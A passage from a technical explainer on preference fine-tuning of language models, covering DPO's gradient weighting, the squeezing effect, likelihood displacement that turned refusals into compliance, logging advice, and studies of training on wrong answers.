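That extra training protected what the model knew about the other authors. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, but raising it further made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, much as a model might keep "The capital is" but lose "Sydney". The resulting model gave fluent, wrong answers about the forgotten authors. This is fine for unlearning, but a developer who wants the model to answer "Canberra" needs training that favours that answer.

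### DPO limits the lead

DPO supplies the missing half. Write m for the amount by which the liked answer's lead over the disliked one has grown since training began:

m = [log p(liked) - log p_ref(liked)] - [log p(disliked) - log p_ref(disliked)]

DPO loss = -log sigmoid(beta × m)

The sigmoid of t is 1 / (1 + exp(-t)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gradient raises log p(liked) and lowers log p(disliked), both with the same weight:

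weight = beta × sigmoid(-beta × m)

At the start, m is 0 and the weight is half of beta. The weight then shrinks as in the table above, with the left-hand column read as the growth in the lead. A larger beta therefore makes the push stronger at first but also makes it fade sooner. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other also solves a problem with the unlikelihood loss. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" begin with the same three words in the same context, so the log-probabilities of those words cancel and DPO pushes only on the last word. However, the cancelling stops once the answers differ, which usually happens within a few words when the answers are long.

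Comparing an answer's probability with the reference model's shows how far it has fallen during training, but not how low it was at the start. A disliked answer that was already extremely unlikely before training still starts with a ratio of exactly 1, so it gets the full starting weight. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, identifies pairs with such "easy negatives" as the ones that cause trouble, because DPO's weight often doesn't reduce their push enough.

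### Where the removed probability goes

When a penalty lowers one token's probability, the total probability of the other tokens must rise by the same amount. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) worked out where that probability goes.

In this example, four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and one gradient step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the last token. Its logit falls by 0.99, while the other logits rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 1.093, 0.405, 0.098 and 0.004. Dividing these by their total, 1.600, gives the third column of the table. The last column shows the result when the same step is applied to the most likely token instead.

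| Token | Before | After penalising D | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Penalising D lowered its probability, but D had almost no probability to lose. About nine tenths of A's gain came from B and C, which were not penalised. Two more steps like this raise A to 0.86 and leave B with 0.12 and C with 0.02. Penalising A works much better, because all three alternatives gain probability.

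Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the penalised token's probability always falls and that the probability of the most likely other token always rises. The remaining tokens can gain or lose probability, and are more likely to lose it when the distribution is already concentrated on one token or when the penalised token was already rare. Both conditions are common in DPO on another model's answers, because a fine-tuned model usually puts most of its probability on one token and may never have been likely to write the disliked answer.

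They looked for the effect in small Pythia and Qwen models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-likelihoods of the liked and disliked answers, and also of texts that DPO never used, such as rephrasings of both answers, replies to other questions and random English sentences. All of these became less likely during the run, except the text made up of the model's most probable token at each position of the liked answer. Its average log-likelihood rose from -113 to -63 in eight passes through the data, a larger gain than the liked answers had made during SFT.

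So DPO had made the text the model was already likely to write even more likely, whether or not people liked it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is also why models sometimes start repeating themselves after long DPO runs.

Their remedy was to run SFT on the disliked answers as well as the liked ones, so that the disliked answers would no longer be rare when DPO penalized them. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge, as one would expect after training on disliked answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six passes, those figures fell to 67% and 54%.

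This account doesn't fit every result. Cai and colleagues got slightly better code when they penalised failing programs that were less likely under their model, so rare disliked answers aren't always the worst ones to penalise. The single-step analysis also leaves out the upward push on the liked answer, which Ren and Sutherland acknowledge can cancel the squeeze when both answers have the same context.

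### When the liked answer falls too

The DPO loss depends only on the change in the lead, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. Here are two possible results of training on one pair with a beta of 0.1.

| | Before | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the liked answer | -100 | -90 | -120 |
| Log-probability of the disliked answer | -105 | -125 | -155 |
| Lead | 5 | 35 | 35 |
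| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The liked answer became 22,000 times more likely in the first run and nearly 500 million times less likely in the second, but the loss would look the same in both.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the second outcome likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the liked one, such as "Canberra is the capital", and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

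Some fall in the probability of liked answers is to be expected, and *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that DPO must cause one. For any new model, the average of log p - log p_ref over answers sampled from the reference model is minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it can never be positive. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, their log-probabilities change by +0.59 and -1.61, which average -0.51. The argument applies to liked answers only if they are a fair sample of what the reference model writes. That is roughly true when the reference model has just had SFT on them, and much less so when a judge has picked them as unusually good.

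Earlier researchers attributed displacement to long answers, large datasets or small models. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, and one-token answers. They first used SFT to teach the model the liked token, then ran DPO on one pair. The table shows how far the liked token's probability fell at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

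| Model | Liked | Disliked | Probability of the liked token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" and "yes" after a space |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

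The first and fourth rows are harmless, though they look alarming, because the model still outputs "yes" with different spacing or capitals. In the other rows, the liked and disliked tokens mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to tokens that mean the opposite.

The four-token example can't explain this. If DPO could move each logit freely, training on a pair of single tokens would raise the liked token's logit and lower the other's, so the liked token would gain probability. But a model computes all its logits from the same list of numbers, the hidden vector, which summarises the text so far. Each token has its own fixed list, and the model computes the token's logit by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Changing the hidden vector therefore changes all the logits at once.

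Suppose each word's list has two entries, one for how negative the word is and one for how short and plain it is. With invented numbers, "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (-2, 1). To increase the lead of "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden vector along their difference, (-1, 1), which is away from negative words. A full step lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 3.

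If the probabilities began at 0.65 for "No", 0.25 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", half a step changes them to 0.44, 0.06 and 0.50. "No" goes from 2.6 times to about 7 times as likely as "Never", which lowers the loss, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes". Real training also changes the tokens' own lists, which favours the liked token. Still, the example shows that subtracting two similar answers removes what they have in common, which may be what the developer wanted.

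### Refusals that turned into compliance

The same thing happened on a task that matters more. Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model itself and treated a refusal as better than a non-refusal. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

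After DPO on these pairs, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training requests, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out requests. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. These pairs are longer versions of the "No" and "Never" example. Training the model to prefer one refusal over the other makes both less likely, and some of the probability they lose goes to answers that comply. Razin and colleagues saw the same drop when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals.

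These answers came from the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland give good reasons to prefer such answers, since the model does not already give them a low probability, but using them did not prevent displacement when the two answers in a pair were too similar.

To find the harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's hidden vectors over all the positions of the liked answer to get a total L, and do the same for the disliked answer to get D. The score is then:

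CHES = L · D - L · L

The dot again means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. If L is (3, 1) and D is (3, 2), the score is 11 - 10, or 1. If D is instead (-1, 3), the score is 0 - 10, or -10, so the second pair is safer to train on. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data and no training.

They sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by this score, took 512 from each of five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. The probability of the liked answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest group. Edit distance did not predict displacement, so removing pairs whose answers have similar wording isn't a good substitute for filtering by this score.

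On the refusal task, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the rates fell again. Training on the full dataset with an added SFT term on the liked refusals also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals by less than filtering did. A simpler rule, dropping any pair in which both answers refuse or neither does, would probably have caught many of the bad pairs here.

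### Following the disliked half through a run

Squeezing describes the effect of a single update. Wang and colleagues argue that it may poorly predict what happens over a whole run, because training on the liked answers also changes the probabilities and the model keeps changing. They developed a method called endpoint probing to separate the two halves of the loss.

They first train a model to the end and collect its answers to a set of prompts that training did not use. These answers are the endpoints. Then they go back to checkpoints saved during the run and ask whether the next update would have made the endpoints more likely. Gradients add up, so they can ask this separately for the liked half and the disliked half:

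score = (gradient of the loss on the endpoints) · (gradient of one half of the training loss)

If the two gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the score is 3, and a small update on that half moves the model towards the endpoints. If they are (2, 1) and (-2, 1), the score is -3, and the update moves the model away from the endpoints. In the paper's tests, the scores tracked the actual effect of one update almost perfectly.

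The score stayed positive throughout training with NPO alone on TOFU, so the penalty by itself steered the model in a consistent direction. With DPO, the result depended on the prompts. When Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on other prompts from that dataset, the liked half did most of the steering and the disliked half had no clear effect. On prompts from the Helpful and Harmless data, the liked half led at first while the disliked half pulled the other way, and later in the run they swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same swap between steps 120 and 150.

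A half can be useful even when its score is negative. Wang and colleagues removed either the disliked half early in the run or the liked half late in it, when its score was negative. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. They conclude that each half restrains the other for part of the run.

In PPO and GRPO, by contrast, updates on above-average answers moved the model towards its final answers throughout training, while updates on below-average answers moved it away. Wang and colleagues think the negative updates keep the model exploring by preventing it from settling too soon on the answers that currently score best. This is plausible, but the scores only show that the two kinds of update opposed each other. Fresh samples alone don't explain the difference from DPO, because DPO on freshly sampled pairs went through the same swap as DPO on fixed pairs.

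More generally, a positive score doesn't show that the disliked half helped, because an endpoint is whatever the model ended up writing, good or bad. If the disliked half pushes a model toward unhelpful outputs late in training, the endpoints will be unhelpful too, and that half will still have a positive score.

Wang and colleagues then used the pattern to adjust the two halves during training. Their version of DPO multiplies the liked half by 2(1 - lambda) and the disliked half by 2 × lambda, and lambda rises steadily from 0 to 1 between two chosen steps. When lambda is 0.5, this is ordinary DPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule raised lambda from step 100 to step 200.

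Qwen3-1.7B trained with ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons with its SFT version, and with several alternative schedules it won between 83.6% and 87.9%. Llama 3 8B won 67.1% with ordinary DPO and between 69.5% and 77.5% with the alternatives. A language model judged the comparisons, and the win rates were not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gains.

The schedules are also hard to reconcile with the removal experiments. The schedules use only the liked half early on and only the disliked half at the end, which is close to what lowered win rates in those experiments. Perhaps the gradual change or the doubled weights explain the different results, but nobody has tested that.

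The evidence for adjusting PPO and GRPO is weaker. The schedule selected for one GRPO task, function calling, kept the weight of the negative half at or above 0.999, and the schedule for PPO on Qwen3-1.7B kept it at or above 0.99. Both scored higher than the standard method, but such tiny changes seem unlikely to explain the gains. A lucky choice among many settings seems at least as likely.

### What to log during a run

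Recording the log-probabilities of liked and disliked answers separately, on pairs kept out of training, is the most useful step and takes the least effort. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer makes long and short answers comparable. Training software often reports the loss, the lead and the share of pairs in the right order, and all three would look excellent in the second run of the earlier table.

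It helps to track the probability of a few texts that are in neither the liked nor the disliked data. One is a rewording of the liked answer. If "Canberra, Australia's capital" gains the probability that "The capital is Canberra" loses, the displacement is of little concern. It also helps to track the opposite of the liked answer when that would be dangerous, such as compliance with an unsafe request.

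Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. In the four-token example it falls from 0.93 to 0.45 after three steps, although the penalty targeted a token with a probability of 0.01. But *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) notes that entropy averages over the whole vocabulary and can miss changes among the leading candidates. For example, if two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 swap probabilities, the entropy stays the same. Recording the probabilities of the top few tokens reveals these changes.

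Repetition is easy to count, for example as the share of four-word phrases that are repeated. Somebody should also read about twenty answers to the same prompts at every checkpoint, because none of the averages would show that the model had begun to give instructions where it used to refuse.

| What the log shows | Likely meaning | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked answers fall, liked ones hold steady or rise | The penalty is doing its job | Nothing |
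| Both fall, disliked ones faster | Likelihood displacement, possibly benign | Read samples, then add a likelihood term or filter the pairs |
| Both fall, entropy drops and the model's favourite tokens gain | Squeezing | A smaller negative weight, fresh samples or a shorter run |
| Disliked answers keep falling at a steady rate | The reference model isn't limiting the push | A larger beta |
| Both rise | The penalty is too weak, or the answers share most of their text | Look at the pairs before raising the penalty |
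| Samples repeat themselves or stop making sense | Advanced squeezing or collapse | Go back to an earlier checkpoint |

### Remedies

Adding a likelihood term is the easiest remedy because it needs no new data. The developer adds -gamma × log p(liked) to the DPO loss, where gamma is a fixed weight. At a beta of 0.1, DPO starts with a weight of 0.05 on each half, so a gamma of 0.05 initially doubles the upward push on the liked answer. Once the lead has grown by 30, DPO's weight is down to 0.005 and the added term is ten times as strong. From then on the run is mostly SFT, which protects the liked answer's probability but also trains the model to imitate everything in that answer, including its faults. If the software averages the added term over tokens instead of summing it, the same gamma has a much weaker effect on long answers.

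Reducing the weight on the disliked half addresses the cause more directly. It also pushes up the probability of text that the two answers share. With equal weights, the upward and downward pushes on a shared opening cancel, but with the disliked half weighted at 0.5, half of the upward push remains. This is usually welcome because it keeps ordinary wording likely. *MaPPO* softens the push on the rejected answer by using prior knowledge about the pair. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser rather than the loss, on the theory that negative updates do their damage along directions where the loss curves steeply.

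Filtering is the first remedy to try when displacement has become dangerous, as with the refusals, because the likelihood term helped less there. But the filter that worked discarded at least 85% of the pairs. That would be a lot of data to lose when training for general conversation, where the fall in probability may be harmless. Filtering also conflicts with the argument for training on near misses, so a developer who wants to use them should watch the liked answers' probabilities especially closely.

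Fresh samples help reduce squeezing. As training proceeds, the model becomes less likely to produce the disliked answers in a fixed dataset, and penalizing unlikely answers does the most harm to everything else. Sampling and ranking new answers from the current model replaces those answers with mistakes that the model still makes. This requires generation and judging at every round, and the new pairs need the same check for similarity as the old ones.

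The amount of SFT before DPO matters too. *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends SFT on the liked answers first if the pairs came from another model, so that those answers are likely under the reference model. But Ren and Sutherland found that the longer this SFT went on, the faster the probability of all the answers fell during DPO, because the model had become more confident and the disliked answers less probable. A short round of SFT is therefore safer than a long one. Including the disliked answers in SFT worked in their tests, but if those answers are harmful, a developer would be teaching the model to write them and relying on DPO to undo it.

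## Testing whether the disliked half of the data helps

A model trained on both liked and disliked answers may improve for reasons unrelated to the disliked ones. It has trained on more text, its developers may have tried more settings, and the liked answers alone might have worked just as well. The win rates of chain of hindsight don't show whether the disliked answers helped, because Liu and colleagues never ran the method on liked answers alone. To find out, a developer needs an ablation, a set of training runs that differ in one ingredient.

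### Four runs on the same prompts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, each with two liked and two disliked answers, and that each prompt is 100 tokens long and each answer 400. Every run in the table trains on 20,000 answers, or 10 million tokens counting the prompt with each answer.

| Run | Answers per prompt | Use of the disliked answers | What the run controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked only | Two liked | None | Extra text and extra updates |
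| Liked plus labelled disliked | One of each | Imitate after "Bad:" | Exposure to disliked text without a penalty |
| Liked plus penalised disliked | One of each | Make less likely | The penalty, on the same answers as the labelled run |
| Disliked only | Two disliked | Make less likely | Help from the liked answers |

If the labelled or penalised run beats the liked-only run, the amount of text can't be the reason. The labelled and penalised runs use the same answers, so a difference between them comes from how they train on the disliked ones. If the disliked-only run improves the model, imitating good answers can't be the cause. A second disliked-only run that imitates the answers without a label would show how much the model can learn from their sound parts.

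This design tests whether a disliked answer helps more than a second liked one. But a developer may have only one liked answer per prompt and many disliked ones available at no extra cost. That developer also needs a training run on the single liked answers alone, to see whether adding the disliked ones helps at all.

The runs need the same prompts because wrong answers come mostly from hard problems. If a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, 90% of its right answers come from the easy half and 90% of its wrong ones from the hard half. Comparing a run trained on all the right answers with one trained on all the wrong answers would then largely compare easy problems with hard ones. Sampling eight answers per problem and keeping only problems with at least two right and two wrong answers avoids this. This filter keeps 93% of the problems that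 the model solves half the time but only 19% of those it solves 90% of the time, so the results apply mainly to problems of medium difficulty.

Two runs trained on the same number of tokens may not be equally well trained. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on either 2,500 long mathematics solutions eight times over or 20,000 solutions once. Both runs took 640 updates of the same size, but the run that repeated the smaller set scored 61.7% on the 2024 AIME and the other scored 48.0%. A test of disliked data should therefore also match the runs in the number of passes through the data. Ren and colleagues also found that scores outside mathematics often fell early in training and later rose above the starting model's, so a comparison at one early checkpoint could easily favour the wrong run.

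Tuning can also favour the penalised run, because it has an extra setting, the strength of the penalty. Suppose a developer tries three learning rates for the liked-only run and nine combinations of settings for the penalised one, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer reports the best score from each, the penalised run will lead by about 0.6 points on average, even if the penalty does nothing. The developer can prevent this by trying the same number of settings for each run and choosing among them using questions outside the final test.

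The final test should cover tasks both like and unlike the training data, since a gain on one may hide a loss on the other. It also needs enough questions, because a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points on 500 questions but 9 points on the 30 problems of an AIME, with one attempt at each. Several runs with different random seeds help distinguish a real difference from a lucky run.

The published studies each cover part of this design, mostly in mathematics, where a program can mark the answers.

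### Penalising failures without rewarding successes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a model only on disliked outputs, using a penalty. Reinforcement learning with a checking program typically gives right answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones -1. They separated these rewards into two runs, one updating the model only on right answers and the other only on wrong answers. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sampled eight fresh answers to each problem in a training set of 7,500 competition problems.

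They tested the models with one attempt per problem and with many, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Given n sampled answers, c of them right, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 10 samples, 2 of them right, and 5 attempts, this gives 1 - 56/252, or 0.78. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

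| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a weight of 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

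Only penalising wrong answers raised the model's score on MATH by 12.5 points with one attempt per problem. Rewarding right answers raised it by 10.9 points but made the model's answers less varied, and with four or more attempts the model solved fewer MATH problems than before training. The AIME results with 256 attempts, 53.3% and 43.3%, are less certain because they represent 16 and 13 problems out of only 30.

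The two runs didn't have equal amounts of text, since each skipped the answers of the other kind. If the model initially solved about 63% of its training problems, as it did in the test, the wrong-only run could learn from about three of every eight samples and the right-only run from about five. The difference grew as the model improved. The wrong-only result is more impressive because that run had less text to learn from.

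In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the downward push on a penalised token with probability p is p(1 - p). For "is" at 0.98 the push is 0.02, for "Sydney" at 0.57 it is 0.25, and for a token at 0.01 it is 0.01. The push is therefore small both for the near-certain grammatical words that the unlikelihood loss damages and for the rare tokens whose penalties cause squeezing. It is small for rare tokens partly because training uses fresh samples, which seldom contain them, so they are seldom penalised. The penalty also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake.

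The method depends on the model already having better answers among its likely ones. Penalising wrong answers brought Qwen3-4B, trained with its long-reasoning mode off, to 94.0% on MATH with one attempt, nearly the 94.5% it reached with that mode on. Rewarding right answers didn't improve it. The model evidently already had the ability, and the penalty made it available in the shorter mode. A model with less hidden ability might gain less, and the tests covered only Qwen models.

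The run trained only on wrong answers also got worse after several hundred updates. The run that kept right answers at a tenth of their usual weight avoided this decline and had the best or nearly the best score in most of the table. A small fixed weight is a simpler alternative to schedules that shift weight between right and wrong answers during training.

### Adding wrong answers to positive-only training

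Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared training on liked outputs alone with training that also penalises disliked ones, in *NFT* (negative-aware fine-tuning). Their baseline was rejection sampling, repeated with new answers in each round. NFT does the same but also learns from the wrong answers.

It starts from the fact that a model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones. If the model solves a problem with probability r, then for any answer:

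old probability = r × (probability among right answers) + (1 - r) × (probability among wrong answers)

The aim is a new model that gives each answer its probability among the right answers. Putting the new model in that place and rearranging gives the probability among wrong answers that it implies:

implied probability among wrong answers = (old - r × new) / (1 - r)

NFT training raises this implied probability for the wrong answers that the old model wrote, which it can do only by lowering the new model's own probability for them.

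In the Australian example, the old model gives "Canberra" 0.35 and "Sydney" 0.57, so r is 0.35. Before any update, the implied probability of "Sydney" is also 0.57. If the new model's probability of "Sydney" falls to 0.20, the implied probability rises to 0.77. If it falls to zero, the implied probability reaches 0.88, the share of the old model's wrong answers that are "Sydney". The loss can't improve beyond that point, so the penalty is limited.

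With one choice of weights for the problems, NFT's update on fresh samples is identical to GRPO's. The methods then differ only once the model has changed from the version that generated the samples. If that change made "Sydney" twice as likely, the formula would multiply its penalty by 2.2. Chen and colleagues found that such strong penalties hurt performance, so they capped the penalty at its starting strength.

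The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. DAPO is a later variant of GRPO.

| Model | Untrained | Right answers only | NFT | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.6 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.6 | 52.8 | 59.2 | 59.9 |

Training on the wrong answers added 3.4 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. Training on right answers alone produced 83% and 78% of NFT's total improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers matter more as models grow, but the smaller model had also received special training in mathematics, so size isn't the only difference between the two.

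This is good evidence that wrong answers help. All the methods used the same problems and general settings, and the 7-billion-parameter results come from three or four runs each. However, if the baseline dropped its wrong answers, it also trained on less text. The tests covered only mathematics, so the results don't show how the penalty affected other abilities.

### Finding the step that went wrong

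In the earlier paper *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made a strong case for training on wrong solutions, provided that the training method could locate the mistake. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on this data. They rejected plain supervised fine-tuning on wrong solutions because they expected it to teach the model more errors.

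Ordinary DPO, which compared whole right and wrong solutions, barely improved with more problems. Cutting each wrong solution off at the step where it went wrong worked better. To find that step, the researchers had the model continue the solution from different points and checked how often it reached the right answer. If six of ten continuations after step three reach the right answer but only one of ten after step four does, step four is probably the mistake. DPO then penalises the solution only up to that step.

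This worked as well as SFT on eight times as much data, though the improvement is smaller than that figure suggests. With SFT on right solutions, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^-0.15 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and D^-0.05 on MATH, where D is the amount of data. At those rates, eight times the data reduces errors by 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Sampling the continuations also requires extra computing and provides information that the liked-only runs didn't have, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the wrong solutions.

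Setlur and colleagues also found that some solutions reached the right answer through wrong or irrelevant steps, and that training on more of these could stop the model improving or make it worse. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that right answers and valid reasoning nearly always go together on familiar problems, but do so less reliably when problems need more steps than those in training. More than half of the invalid solutions passed every check of their syntax and arithmetic. The data for a liked-only run can therefore contain a good deal of bad reasoning that checking the final answers won't reveal.

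### Failed attempts by agents

Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, produce many failed attempts that developers would otherwise discard. In *Learning from Failure* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned agents on failed attempts with a prefix marking them as failures. This matches the labelled run in the design above. Tian and colleagues point out that such work doesn't show whether the failed attempts would be useful without the label.

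Showing an agent its failed call can also make it more likely to repeat that call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters on tool use and program repair. After a model had seen its call fail, its probability of choosing the same call again from a fixed set of options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the text of the failed call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

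Gumaan put the failures in the prompt without training the model, so a model that has learned what a failure label means might behave differently. But chain of hindsight also puts a bad answer before a good one. A developer who uses it to train agents should count how often the agents repeat a failed call.

### Imitating wrong solutions without a label

The most surprising result comes from Tian and colleagues, who trained models to imitate wrong mathematics solutions alone, without any penalty. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.5% on general reasoning before this training. Training on wrong solutions raised that average by about 22 points, while training on right ones raised it by only 7. Either kind raised the model's mathematics average by 12.5 points.

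They also trained on solutions to questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and on mixtures of right and wrong solutions. The table averages the published scores of their five models.

| Training solutions | Trained on mathematics: mathematics | Trained on mathematics: general | Trained on MMLU: mathematics | Trained on MMLU: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 40.1 | 30.7 | 40.1 |
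| Marked right | 50.4 | 53.4 | 44.5 | 64.4 |
| Marked wrong | 49.8 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| Both | 50.1 | 65.2 | 45.2 | 63.7 |

Training on the mixture of right and wrong mathematics solutions worked about as well as training on the wrong ones alone, both in mathematics and elsewhere. But the mixture was apparently twice as large as either of the other sets, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of text.

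Many of the solutions marked wrong may have been correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sorted them by type of error, put 71% of the mathematics solutions in the "Evaluation System" class. Its instructions define this class as cases where the reference answer was incorrect or the marking program misread a correct answer.

That figure could be too high. Gemini had to assign every solution one type of error, and it may have attributed the error to the marking when it couldn't find a mistake in a long and plausible argument. Some of the solutions were certainly wrong. In one example, the model had to read a car's average speed from a graph. It read each unit on the vertical axis as 40 miles instead of 20, did everything else correctly, and answered 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A solution like this has one bad step and many good ones. Tian and colleagues didn't run the obvious test, which was to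 repeat the training without the "Evaluation System" class.

Misgrading would explain why models learned mathematics as well from solutions marked wrong as from those marked right. Only 23% of the MMLU solutions marked wrong were in the same class, and there, training on solutions marked right gave general reasoning scores 2.4 points higher. Misgrading is unlikely on Countdown, a number puzzle, because a program can check each answer by doing the arithmetic. Chandra and colleagues trained three models on Countdown, and these reached 34% to 38% with right solutions and 16% to 21% with wrong ones. The three tasks also differ in other ways, but the advantage of right solutions was larger where the marking was more reliable.

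Misgrading doesn't explain the 12-point gap on general reasoning after training on mathematics. If most of the solutions marked wrong were actually right, the gap would be harder to attribute to mistakes. The difficulty of the problems might explain it instead. Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions but don't report matching them by problem, so the wrong ones probably came from harder problems. A model trained on the wrong solutions wrote words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often, but it could also have learned to do this from correct solutions to hard problems.

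The format of the answers may matter as well. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model must usually have given answers that the marking program couldn't read. MMLU-Pro also showed the largest gap for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 53.7% after training on wrong solutions and 32.7% after training on right ones. Training on right mathematics solutions may have taught it to finish with a number instead of an option's letter. Counting the unreadable answers from each model would settle this.

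Stopping the training earlier would not have closed the gap. The model trained on right solutions reached its best average on general reasoning, 52.7%, after 10 of the 20 passes. At that point, the model trained on wrong solutions was already at 64.3%.

Ren and colleagues seem to contradict the result, because they found that training on low-quality mathematics solutions also harmed performance outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,000 short solutions written by people. Its score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% on programming, from 44.1% to 38.4% on graduate-level science and from 64.2% to 52.8% on following instructions. Training on a larger Qwen3 model's solutions to the same problems, with the long reasoning removed, raised all three scores.

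However, Ren and colleagues use "low-quality" for solutions with faults such as missing steps, and didn't select them for having wrong answers. The two sets of solutions also had different authors, and Chandra and colleagues found that models learn better from text written by models. So this result suggests that careless or unfamiliar writing may do harm, but it provides little evidence about whether wrong answers do.

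Another of their results casts more doubt on Tian and colleagues' explanation. Training Qwen3-14B on long, verified solutions to mathematics problems raised its MMLU-Pro score from 61.8% to 74.4% in 640 updates, compared with about 570 updates in Tian and colleagues' runs. Training only on correct solutions can therefore greatly improve general reasoning, at least for this newer model. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* reports that replacing wrong solutions with new correct ones made little difference, which supports the same conclusion.

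Di and colleagues took three models that had already been through reinforcement learning and gave them further SFT on wrong mathematics solutions. Each model's average score over seven tests fell, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. On the two tests outside mathematics, some scores rose and others fell. The researchers did not do a matching run on correct solutions, so further SFT of any kind might have lowered the averages as much.

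For developers who want to keep both kinds of solution, Tian and colleagues propose giving more weight to solutions that the model is slow to learn:

weight = alpha × (1 - sigmoid(beta × fall in loss since the previous pass))

With alpha at 1 and beta at 12, a solution whose loss fell by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.23, and one whose loss fell by 0.01 gets 0.47. Early in training, the solutions with the largest weights were mostly wrong. Weighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 52.7% to 55.2% in mathematics and from 65.6% to 67.3% on general reasoning, compared with training on the same mixture without weights. Weighting is a useful way to train on mixed data, but both runs included the wrong solutions, so the comparison doesn't test whether including them helped.

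### Gains and losses by task

The next table gives the change in percentage points compared with training on liked answers only, unless noted otherwise. It includes several experiments from earlier sections that had a liked-only run.

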